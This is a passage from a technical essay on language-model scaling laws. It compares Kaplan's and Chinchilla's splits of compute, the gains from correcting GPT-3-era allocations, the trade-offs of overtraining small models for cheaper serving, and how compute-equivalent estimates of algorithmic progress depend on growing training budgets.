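The C in C^0.73 is ambiguous. Kaplan and colleagues define it as the compute a run would need with very small batches, which make training extremely slow. As a compromise, they propose a larger "critical" batch size. Training at that size takes twice as much compute as the minimum but far fewer steps, so a developer who uses it should put only half the real compute budget into the formula.

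Gundlach and colleagues put the whole compute budget into Kaplan's formula for model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind seem to have put in half. For their test at 10²¹ FLOP, they gave Kaplan's recommended size as 4.68 billion parameters, which is exactly what the formula yields for 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The full 10²¹ gives 7.7 billion. Halving the budget looks closer to what Kaplan's team intended, because their formula for the amount of training text assumes the critical batch size. It also makes Kaplan's advice less extreme, with smaller models and more text. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, halving reduces the gain from a factor of 3.7 to 2.2 with Hoffmann's constants, and to 1.5 with the refitted ones.

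Ho and colleagues appear to have used another part of Kaplan's paper altogether. By their description, they defined a loss formula for each of the two scaling laws and found the lowest loss that Kaplan's formula allows at each budget. They then worked out how much compute Hoffmann's formula needs to reach that loss. Taken literally, this cannot produce their figures. Kaplan's formula for the loss as a function of model size and text is

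L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³/N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³/D]^0.103

Taking training compute C as 6ND, the lowest loss Kaplan's formula gives at GPT-3's budget is 1.66. Hoffmann's formula has an unavoidable loss of 1.69, so it can't reach 1.66 with any amount of compute. Losses from the two formulas aren't on a common scale, because the formulas were fitted to different text, tokenized differently, and Kaplan's has no term for unavoidable loss.

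A slightly different procedure comes close to the published range. It takes only the best N and D from Kaplan's formula and evaluates that split with Hoffmann's formula, as Gundlach and colleagues do with their version of Kaplan's advice. The gain is then about 1.7 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's scale, and 3.8 at PaLM's, against the published 1.75 and 4. Ho and colleagues also remark that GPT-3 and PaLM, with 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, were close to the ratios Kaplan's laws give. Kaplan's L(N, D) formula gives similar ratios, 1.8 and 1.3, while Gundlach's version of C^0.73 gives 0.2 and 0.08. It seems likely that the two studies made much the same calculation but interpreted Kaplan's advice differently.

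In the L(N, D) formula, D is the size of a fixed collection of text. The model may read that text many times until its loss on unseen text stops falling, in which case compute is no longer 6ND. Kaplan's team did not intend this formula for dividing a compute budget, and they based their recommendations about compute on their formula for training steps instead.

For GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the different readings give these results:

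| Split of the budget | N | D | Gain, Hoffmann's constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C^0.73, whole budget | 513 billion | 102 billion | 11 | 5.5 |
| C^0.73, half the budget | 312 billion | 168 billion | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Minimum of Kaplan's L(N, D) | 171 billion | 307 billion | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The last two rows are nearly the same. A formula that Kaplan's team had not meant for choosing a model's size describes GPT-3 much better than the formula they had meant for that purpose, whether or not OpenAI's engineers chose GPT-3's size in this way.

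### GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM as built

Although OpenAI cited Kaplan's analysis, it trained GPT-3 with about a third of the parameters and three times the text that Gundlach's version of Kaplan's advice calls for. An estimate of what the correction saved in practice should start from what developers did. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many developers were following, and that their figure is therefore not causal evidence about the history of AI.

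Working out the gain for a real model needs only its N and D. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give these penalties with Hoffmann's printed constants:

- Size penalty: 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.061
- Data penalty: 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.251
- Total: 0.312

With the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would match GPT-3's reducible loss of 0.312 using about 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, so the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.0.

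With the refitted constants, the size penalty hardly changes, at 0.059, but the data penalty drops to 0.132. The best split then reaches the same loss with 1.92 × 10²³ FLOP, using a model of 41 billion parameters and about 780 billion tokens, so the gain is a factor of only 1.6. GPT-3 was trained on too little text, and if that shortage did less harm than Hoffmann's formula implies, fixing it saves less compute.

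The same calculation for other models gives the figures below. PaLM's 1.44 tokens per parameter corresponds to about 780 billion tokens. The middle column uses Hoffmann's unrounded exponents.

| Model | Hoffmann's constants, as printed | Hoffmann's constants, unrounded | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

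Rounding alone adds about a quarter to each gain, though it changes one exponent by only 0.005. It probably also explains part of Ho's figure of 4, because the reconstruction gives 3.8 for PaLM with the printed constants but only 3.0 with the unrounded ones.

Among these models, the gain does not simply rise with compute. PaLM used five times as much compute as Gopher, but Google trained it on more than twice as much text, so its split between parameters and tokens was slightly better. Megatron-Turing NLG had the worst split, at half a token per parameter, and was the closest to Kaplan's published advice. Kaplan's C^0.73 rule, applied to half the model's training compute, gives about 640 billion parameters, and its developers used 530 billion.

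The refitted constants deserve the most weight of the three sets because they agree with DeepMind's two other methods. Using them, a better split of compute between model size and training data would have cut the compute for GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0.

### Do the finished models agree?

DeepMind's own experiments offer a rough check, and they lean towards a larger effect than the refit predicts.

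Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.026 lower than Gopher's under the refitted formula and 0.057 lower under Hoffmann's printed constants. On the general web pages in the Pile, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.667 bits per byte for Chinchilla and 0.691 for Gopher. Bits per byte is the loss per character in base 2, whereas the formula gives loss per token, so comparing them requires an assumption about token length. At 4.3 characters per token, which Kaplan and colleagues found for their web text, the measured difference is about 0.07 in loss per token.

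The measured difference is larger than either set of constants predicts. Part of it came from changes to Chinchilla's optimiser, and part perhaps from test text that was also in its training data. If the split between parameters and text had caused all of it, even the gains in the left-hand column of the last table would be too low. Nobody has separated these effects at that scale, so we can't use the measured difference to tell which constants are right.

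In DeepMind's cleaner test at 10²¹ FLOP, the smaller model had a clear advantage. The refitted formula predicts that the larger model, with 4.74 billion parameters, would have a loss only about 0.01 above the best possible at that budget, equivalent to a gain of 1.1. With the printed constants, the difference is 0.03 and the gain is 1.3. Kaplan's team estimated that retraining a model from a different random starting point changes the loss by roughly 0.02. A difference of 0.01 would therefore be hard to see in a single pair of runs, which makes DeepMind's clear result a little hard to reconcile with the refit. One pair of models is too little evidence to overturn a fit to 240 runs, but it is a reason not to treat the lower figures as exact.

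### A defensible range

For the large models of 2020 to early 2022, a reasonable range for the gain is a factor of 1.6 to 4, and the best single figure is about 2. The low end comes from GPT-3 with the refitted constants, and the high end comes from Gopher with Hoffmann's printed constants. Megatron-Turing NLG falls inside the range with the refitted constants but outside it with either version of the original ones. For training runs of 10²¹ FLOP or less, the gain was probably below 2 even for a developer who followed Kaplan strictly.

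Within this range, the choice of constants matters most. Changing from Hoffmann's printed values to the refitted ones cuts each gain roughly in half. Gains of tenfold or more also assume that developers would have kept scaling model size as C^0.73 as their budgets grew. Under that assumption, the gain has no upper limit, and at very large budgets it grows about tenfold for each hundredfold increase in compute.

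Kaplan's paper itself gave developers a reason not to go that far. Its trends contradict each other at a budget the paper puts, very roughly, at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's. An analyst comparing two written recipes can still use M(C) if they state the budget with the result. For a history of how efficiently developers trained their models, the relevant figure is the one for the models they built, which is closer to 2.

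## Is training past the Chinchilla point progress?

Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run but more expensive to train. If algorithmic progress means needing less training compute for a given loss, overtraining is a step backwards. By the refitted loss formula, Meta used more than five times as much compute to train the 8-billion version of Llama 3 as it would have needed to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and training data. Meta did so deliberately, and for a heavily used model the extra training can lower the combined cost of training and running it. Overtraining looks like progress only if running costs are counted, and even then much of the saving may come from having more users rather than from new knowledge.

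### Adding the cost of serving

Serving a model means running it for users after training. It takes about 2N operations per token, compared with 6N in training, because the model only makes predictions and nothing adjusts its parameters. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put both costs into one sum:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

S is the number of tokens served over the model's lifetime, counting both the text users send and the text the model writes. Hoffmann's team fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team, at Databricks, fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that reach it with the least total compute. If nobody uses the model, S is zero and the two problems have the same solution.

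No neat formula gives the best N and D for a chosen loss and demand, so Sardana and colleagues solved for them numerically. The condition that the solution has to meet is simple, though, and follows from the sum above and Hoffmann's loss formula:

(α × A/N^α) / (β × B/D^β) = 1 + S/(3D)

The left side compares how much the loss would fall with slightly more parameters and with slightly more text. The right side compares the compute each would require. Extra text adds only to training compute, but extra parameters also add to the compute needed to serve each token. When S is zero, the right side is 1, which gives Hoffmann's condition for the best split. As S grows, the best model becomes smaller and is trained on more text.

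Sardana and colleagues recommend little change from a compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters if expected demand is 100 billion tokens. Their model of equal quality has 6 billion parameters and trains on 1.18 times as much text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model when expected demand is 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28%. They used Hoffmann's original constants, which favour long training. The published saving implies that their 30-billion-parameter baseline was already trained on about 52 tokens per parameter, well above the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

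The method requires a developer to forecast demand before training starts. It also assumes that two models with the same loss attract the same number of requests. Sardana and colleagues note that the smaller model may attract more because it responds faster. The extra requests would then use some of the saved compute.

### Halving and quartering Chinchilla

Chinchilla itself makes a good example. The refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give these penalties for its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

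- Size penalty: 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.0815
- Data penalty: 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0752
- Total: 0.1567

Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size penalty by a factor of 2^0.3478, or 1.27, to 0.1037. To keep the total at 0.1567, the data penalty has to fall to 0.0530. That takes 2.6 times as much text, or 3.6 trillion tokens. With half the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens, training takes 1.3 times the compute.

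Training the smaller model takes an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Each served token saves 2 × 35 billion operations, so the savings offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens. The table repeats the calculation for a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size. Its last column uses the condition above to find the number of served tokens at which each model uses the least total compute of any size with this loss.

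| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Served tokens to pay back | Cheapest at a demand of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1× | – | near zero |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3× | 2.5 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2× | 24 trillion | 360 trillion |

The first halving of model size takes little extra compute because the loss changes little near the best split. The second takes much more because the size penalty uses up most of the 0.1567 allowance, leaving only 0.025 for the data penalty. That is a third of Chinchilla's, and each further cut in the data penalty takes much more text than the last. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds 0.1567, so according to the formula no amount of text would bring the model to Chinchilla's loss.

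These figures are sensitive to small errors. Besiroglu's team could read a single loss from DeepMind's chart to within about 0.01. If the formula's size penalty for the 17.5-billion model is off by that much in either direction, the text needed could be anywhere from 12 trillion to 120 trillion tokens. For the 35-billion model, the same error gives a range of 2.3 trillion to 6.5 trillion.

### Chip time and money

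An operation usually costs more in serving a model than in training it. During training, a chip processes large batches of text and stays busy. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their theoretical speed in training and in reading the user's text, but at only 1% in writing answers. Their typical request has 70 tokens of input and 215 of output.

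Chinchilla's split is much less efficient when measured in money than in operations. For a 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens, it wastes only 1.3% of total compute but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of the same quality.

At these rates, the average served token takes about 38 times as much chip time per operation as a training token. If chip time cost the same for training and serving, the 35-billion-parameter model in the example would break even after about 67 billion served tokens, rather than 2.5 trillion. Sardana and colleagues mention that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day, and at 2 billion a day the model would break even in about a month.

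The true figure probably lies between the two. Sardana's team describes 1% as the low end for serving, and developers can do better by processing many users' requests together. The team also assumes that companies serve their models on cheaper chips with numbers rounded to 8 bits, and that this rounding doesn't harm the model's quality. Cheaper serving weakens the case for a smaller model.

### From LLaMA to the models of 2026

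Touvron and colleagues started from the same argument in 2023, without the formula. Their 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on 77 tokens per parameter, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single graphics chip. Meta and other developers then trained models on far more tokens per parameter.

The table lists models whose developers disclosed the amount of training text. The last column compares each model's training compute with the compute needed to reach the same predicted loss at the best split between model size and training text, using the refitted constants.

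| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 1 trillion | 149 | 1.4× |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2 trillion | 286 | 1.9× |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 6 trillion | 857 | 3.3× |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 5.5× |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 214 | 1.7× |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.1× |

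Meta trained the largest of its three Llama 3 models close to the compute-optimal point and the two smaller ones far past it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company fitted its own scaling law using training runs of up to 10²² FLOP. For the flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built almost exactly that. Meta trained the smaller models on about as much text as the flagship and found that they performed better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to serve.

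Small research groups followed the same approach. *TinyLlama* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on about a trillion tokens, repeated up to three times. That is about 2,700 tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

Ratios of tokens to parameters aren't exactly comparable across model families because tokens differ in length. A Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so a trillion Llama 3 tokens hold about a quarter more text.

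By 2026 the ratio of training tokens to parameters had become ambiguous for many models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) lists models whose parameters anyone can download. Some are dense, such as Qwen3.8-27B and the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5, but many others use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 6 billion of its 180 billion. If DeepSeek had trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, the ratio would be 53 counting every parameter and about 1,150 counting only the active ones. Only the active parameters determine the compute per token, in both training and serving. The design therefore gives developers another way to reduce the compute needed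 to serve a model, and a high ratio of tokens to active parameters need not mean overtraining in the sense of the formula.

Overtraining also explains only part of the improvement in small models. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B answered 69.4% of MMLU questions correctly. Chinchilla scored 67.6% with nearly nine times the parameters and about four fifths of the training compute. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 8 billion parameters cannot reach Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text. Something other than longer training must have contributed, and Meta credits much of the improvement to better data. The two models also differed in tuning, and the formula predicts loss rather than benchmark scores.

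*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes another explanation for small models that perform well with little compute. They may be distilled, meaning trained on the output of a larger model. The essay cites an estimate that the compute needed to serve a given quality falls about threefold a year, and attributes most of this to distillation from improving large models. Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve its smaller ones after their main training. When a company does this, some of the compute behind the small model was used to train the large one, and the table above leaves it out.

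### Does the loss keep falling?

Almost all of Hoffmann's runs used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so there was little data to support the formula at the higher ratios developers were now using. Some researchers doubted that very long training would work. Harm de Vries suggested in 2023 that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could not match the compute-optimal model, however much text it was trained on.

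Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and without repeating any text. The loss was still falling at the highest ratio, but they trained only the 150-million-parameter model that far. The larger ones stopped at 1,000 tokens per parameter or below because of the cost. Average scores on a large set of tests, from general knowledge to arithmetic, rose as the loss fell.

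They take this as evidence against a critical size, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In Hoffmann's formula, too, every model keeps improving with more text, but its loss approaches a floor set by its size penalty. A model can therefore keep improving without ever reaching a particular target. The refitted formula puts the smallest model that can reach Chinchilla's loss at about 15% of Chinchilla's size, half of de Vries's figure.

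In one study, plots of loss against training compute for different ratios of training tokens to parameters were nearly parallel from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter. A developer who keeps to a high ratio therefore wastes about the same proportion of training compute at every scale, whereas one who follows Kaplan's allocation wastes a growing proportion as compute budgets rise.

Sardana's team also mentions a study in which Gadre and colleagues trained about 100 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at ratios between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter. Gadre's team also found that the loss was predictable and tracked performance on practical tasks. So developers can use small experiments to plan an overtrained model, at least within that range.

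Predicting the benefit of longer training from experiments at ordinary ratios is less safe. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the loss formula only to their runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated that benefit. Their constants also changed a great deal as they added the longer runs, with the estimate of E, the unavoidable loss, rising from 0.17 to 1.45. No version of the fit described the 150-million-parameter models well. With only 47 runs, the constants mean little, but the direction of the error matters for the example above. Besiroglu's constants come from Hoffmann's runs, so the 29 trillion tokens for the 17.5-billion-parameter model are more likely to be too few than too many.

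Part of the trouble may lie in the form of the equation. Hoffmann's formula adds a term for size to a term for text, as if the benefit of more text were the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 training runs with ratios of every kind. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They propose

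L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

where k is fitted along with the other constants, and k = 1 gives Hoffmann's formula. In a test on longer training runs that they had held back, the average error fell from 1.98% to 0.88%. An error of 2% sounds harmless, but at Chinchilla's loss it is about 0.04, which is more than the entire data penalty of the 17.5-billion model.

The reasoning of the worked example still holds under the new formula. Two models have the same loss whenever the sum inside the brackets is the same, whatever the value of k, so a developer can still trade parameters for text in the same way. However, the constants and the amounts of text are different.

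### Running out of text, and fine-tuning

The formula also treats every token as new. Sardana and colleagues assume that the developer has enough text, and contrast this with work by Muennighoff and colleagues on training with repeated text. That assumption is doubtful for the 17.5-billion-parameter model in the example, which needs 29 trillion tokens, nearly twice what Meta collected for Llama 3. A developer with less text would have to repeat some of it, as Zhang's team did with TinyLlama, or train a larger model.

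Another possible drawback appears after the main training, when developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. If so, two models with the same loss before fine-tuning may perform differently afterwards, and comparing them at equal loss, as the whole calculation does, makes the smaller, overtrained model look better than it is.

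In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found signs of this effect when they fine-tuned small models on three collections of exam-like questions. Fine-tuning lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters somewhat, but the ratio stayed well above Chinchilla's.

### Many attempts at each question

The main subject of that study is a use of models that Sardana's sum leaves out. A system can run a model on the same question many times and keep the best answer. A small model is worse on each attempt but can make more attempts for the same compute. Roberts and colleagues therefore chose N, D and the number of attempts k together, under separate limits on training compute and on compute per served token:

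6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ serving budget

The measure of success is the chance that at least one of the k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts.

The team started with 85 models from Porian's experiments and trained 21 more on much more text per parameter. All had fewer than a billion parameters. At a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a serving budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On a typical task, predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded on 49.9% of the passages and one with 455 million on 27.3%. The budgets imply that the small model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts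 at each passage, while the large one trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and had two attempts.

On fine-tuned models the advantage was sometimes smaller. For one set of science questions, the overtrained model solved 66.8% and the conventional one 57.6%.

These results give a reason for overtraining that doesn't depend on how many people use the model, as it does in Sardana's calculation. A smaller model is the better choice even for a single question, if the system can make several attempts. The practical value depends on recognising the right answer among 27, which is easy when the task is to write a program that passes a test and hard for most other requests. The evidence also comes from very small models, and both kinds of model scored close to zero on the hardest tasks. Roberts and colleagues extrapolate their curves to 10²⁵ FLOP and still find that heavy overtraining is best,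 but that is about 400,000 times the compute of their largest runs.

### A trade or an advance?

The change from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's differs in kind from the later move past Chinchilla's, as becomes clear when training compute and serving compute are counted separately. All four comparisons below are at equal loss and use the refitted constants.

| Change | Training compute | Compute per served token |
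|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to the best split for its loss | 1.6× less | 4.3× less |
| Chinchilla to 35 billion parameters | 1.3× more | 2× less |
| Chinchilla to 17.5 billion parameters | 5.2× more | 4× less |
| Best split for Llama 3 8B's loss to the model Meta built | 5.5× more | 4.2× less |

The Chinchilla correction removed a mistake. Correcting GPT-3's split would have saved compute in both training and serving, so there was no reason to prefer the old split for any number of users. The condition for minimizing total compute confirms this, because its right side, 1 + S/(3D), can never be less than 1. For GPT-3 the left side is 0.43, so the model's size would be justified only if the number of served tokens were negative. For the overtrained models the left side is above 1, so each is the right choice at some level of demand. These models use more compute in training to save compute in serving.

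The main argument against calling overtraining algorithmic progress is that Hoffmann's 2022 formula already included the tradeoff between model size and training data. Anyone who expected many users could have calculated it from the published constants. The gain also depends on demand, unlike the gain from a better architecture. A company training a model for a single experiment would lose nothing by returning to about 20 tokens per parameter. The practice was not new either, since RoBERTa-Large was trained on thousands of tokens per parameter before Chinchilla.

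There is a reasonable case that training past the Chinchilla point is progress. Companies pay for serving as well as training, and a measure that leaves out most of their costs can miss real improvements. At a demand of 9.4 trillion tokens, the 35-billion model reaches Chinchilla's loss with about 25% less total compute, a gain of 1.3 when serving is counted. If AI research were automated, serving models with less compute would also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the choice of measure matters for r.

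Developers also learned that overtraining was less risky than it had seemed. In 2022 nobody had shown that the loss would keep falling predictably at hundreds of tokens per parameter, and de Vries had a plausible reason to think that small models would eventually be unable to catch up with larger ones. Sardana's and Gadre's experiments reduced that uncertainty. Roberts's result goes further, since the overtrained models solved more problems with the same training and serving budgets. If it holds for large models, then some overtraining is a gain on tasks where a system can check its answers, however compute is counted.

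One way to separate knowledge from demand is to ask whether a developer who expected the same use would have chosen differently a few years earlier. For most overtrained models, the developer would probably have made the same choice or a similar one. Touvron and colleagues published their objection to Hoffmann's rule eleven months after the rule appeared, and they had already trained their models by then. Afterwards, the number of users and the supply of text accounted for most of the growth, which explains much of the rise from 149 tokens per parameter to 1,875 without any new discovery about training.

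An analyst who counts the saving in serving also has to count the extra training. Multiplying GPT-3's factor of 1.6 in training by Llama 3 8B's factor of 4.2 in serving gives an apparent gain of almost 7. No developer ever had that gain, because Llama 3 8B's saving in serving came with a 5.5-fold increase in training compute.

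## Why can one correction look like years of progress?

Correcting Kaplan's allocation saves more compute at larger budgets. If an analyst keeps comparing new models with models trained by Kaplan's rule, the saving grows as long as budgets grow, even if nobody has a new idea. This growth alone can look like progress of about 1.6× a year. Compared with models that already use Chinchilla's split, the same new models show no progress. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, a halving of the compute needed about every eight months, also depends partly on growing budgets, but the correction probably accounts for little of the estimated progress.

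### One idea, three growth rates

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training budgets among notable models grow 4.1× a year. The table starts at 10²² FLOP and applies that growth for three years. Each column gives the compute-equivalent gain of Chinchilla's split over a different reference algorithm, which is the older method used for comparison. All the figures use Hoffmann's printed constants, as does the formula M(C) for the gain over Kaplan's rule.

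| Year | Budget (FLOP) | Gain over Kaplan's rule | Gain over a fixed 1.7 tokens per parameter | Gain over Chinchilla's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²² | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²² | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 8.8 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 15 | 3.1 | 1 |

The gain over Kaplan's rule grows by about 1.6× a year between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Growth then speeds up, because the shortage of text comes to dominate the loss and the gain approaches a power law in compute, C^0.508. With compute growing 4.1× a year, the apparent progress tends towards 4.1^0.508, or about 2.05× a year. With the refitted constants from Besiroglu's team, growth is slower, at about 1.4× a year over the same range, and tends towards 1.9×.

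Nobody in this example discovers anything after year 0. The developer uses the same split throughout and only buys more chips. But a developer still following Kaplan's rule would have used its compute less and less efficiently as it scaled up.

The middle column is closer to what happened. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, and a developer who kept that ratio as budgets rose would have wasted a nearly constant share of compute. The gain over that developer grows by only about 7% a year, and with the refitted constants it falls slightly. So the correction can look like years of steady progress only when it is measured against Kaplan's written advice rather than the models of the time.

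Gundlach and colleagues give another example, the mixture of experts. They estimate that this design halves the compute needed to train a transformer, at any scale. If developers keep training such models on growing compute budgets, the efficiency gain over a dense transformer stays at a factor of 2, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. But the same models' gain over an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before the transformer, grows by about 63% a year. Transformers make better use of extra compute, so the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow.

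*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this to an extreme. The usual method assumes that

capability = A × C

where A is the quality of the algorithms, and finds A by dividing capability by compute. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the part of growth that labour and capital do not explain. Suppose that the truth is instead

capability = min(A, C) × C

Once A is larger than C, capability equals C². An analyst who divides by C gets C, and reports that algorithms are improving by 4.1× a year, exactly as fast as budgets grow. If budgets stopped growing, capability would stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. The real world is surely less extreme, but the example shows that analysts using the usual method can attribute to better algorithms gains that come entirely from larger budgets.

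### How the eight-month figure came about

The estimate by Ho and colleagues rests on published results for two collections of Wikipedia articles and for the Penn Treebank, an older collection of annotated text. Researchers have tested language models on these for many years, which makes it possible to compare a model from 2012 with one from 2023. The team fitted a version of Hoffmann's loss formula to 231 models:

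L = (A/N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−ht)

Here t is time in years. The factors with g and h shrink the two penalties over time, so a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Effective model size grows at the rate g/α and effective data at the rate h/β. The rate of progress is the growth rate of effective compute, which is the sum of the two.

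The estimates are α = 0.068, β = 0.040, g = 0.004 and h = 0.036. The ratios g/α and h/β are about 0.06 and 0.90 a year, so almost all the measured progress is in getting more out of the same text. Neither g nor h alone is distinguishable from zero, but their errors offset each other, so the sum of the two ratios is more certain. The median doubling time for effective compute is 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3).

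Ho and colleagues also extrapolate the trend from 2014 to 2023 and get a total gain of about 22,000×. This well-known number is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190×, and one of 4.5 months gives 17 million. The researchers never observed a gain of even 10,000× between two models in their data, and they warn that the extrapolation ignores how gains depend on scale. Some of the newer ideas might do little for a very small model, so a model trained with 22,000 times less compute can't be expected to match a large model from 2014.

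### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions could account for the 22,000× gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a modern model at a time with an older one. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most components contributed little. A newer activation function gave a 1.17× gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×. The largest gain from a single change was 1.87×, which came from changing how the network normalises its internal signals.

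The gains also overlapped. When the team reverted four components together to build a "retro" transformer, similar to the original 2017 design, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55× difference, but the measured difference was 1.33×. The modern transformer beat an LSTM by 7.9×, compared with a predicted 21.7×. Even with generous allowances from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total at this small scale was about 76×, which leaves a factor of about 290 to explain.

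To explain it, they trained the modern transformer, the retro transformer and the LSTM at many sizes and measured how fast the loss fell with compute. For the two transformers the loss above the unavoidable minimum fell at nearly the same rate, as C^−0.093 and C^−0.089. For the LSTM it fell more slowly, as C^−0.067. The components that developers added after 2017 therefore save about the same proportion at any budget, while the switch from LSTM to transformer saves more as budgets rise. Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives the following:

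| Step | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent steps make up 88% of the total. These figures come from the revised study; the 2025 preprint gave a total of 6,930× and a share of 91%. The revised total is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho's, and Gundlach's team suggests that better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions could explain the difference.

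The estimate rests on very small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. By the 6ND estimate, none of the runs used much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the lines to about 100,000 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in either direction. If the lines still pass through the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If only the exponents change, so that the lines miss the measured losses, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent steps still account for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better tuning of the LSTM might reduce the difference between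 the exponents, since hardly anyone has studied how to scale up LSTMs.

Unlike the rest, the 3.7× for the correction was calculated, because nobody trained a transformer with Kaplan's split for this study. The researchers took the results for the retro transformer, which they had trained with a good split, and used M(C) to calculate how much worse it would have been with Kaplan's. The product of the first two steps, about 1,300×, is thus the gain from a well-balanced LSTM to a well-balanced transformer. Kaplan's mistake makes the first step smaller by a factor of 3.7, and the correction restores that factor. If the correction were worth only 1.5×, the first step would rise to about 870×, and the total and the 88% would not change.

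In this account, the correction adds nothing to progress over the whole period. It looks like progress only when measured from a starting point between 2020 and 2022, after the loss but before the recovery.

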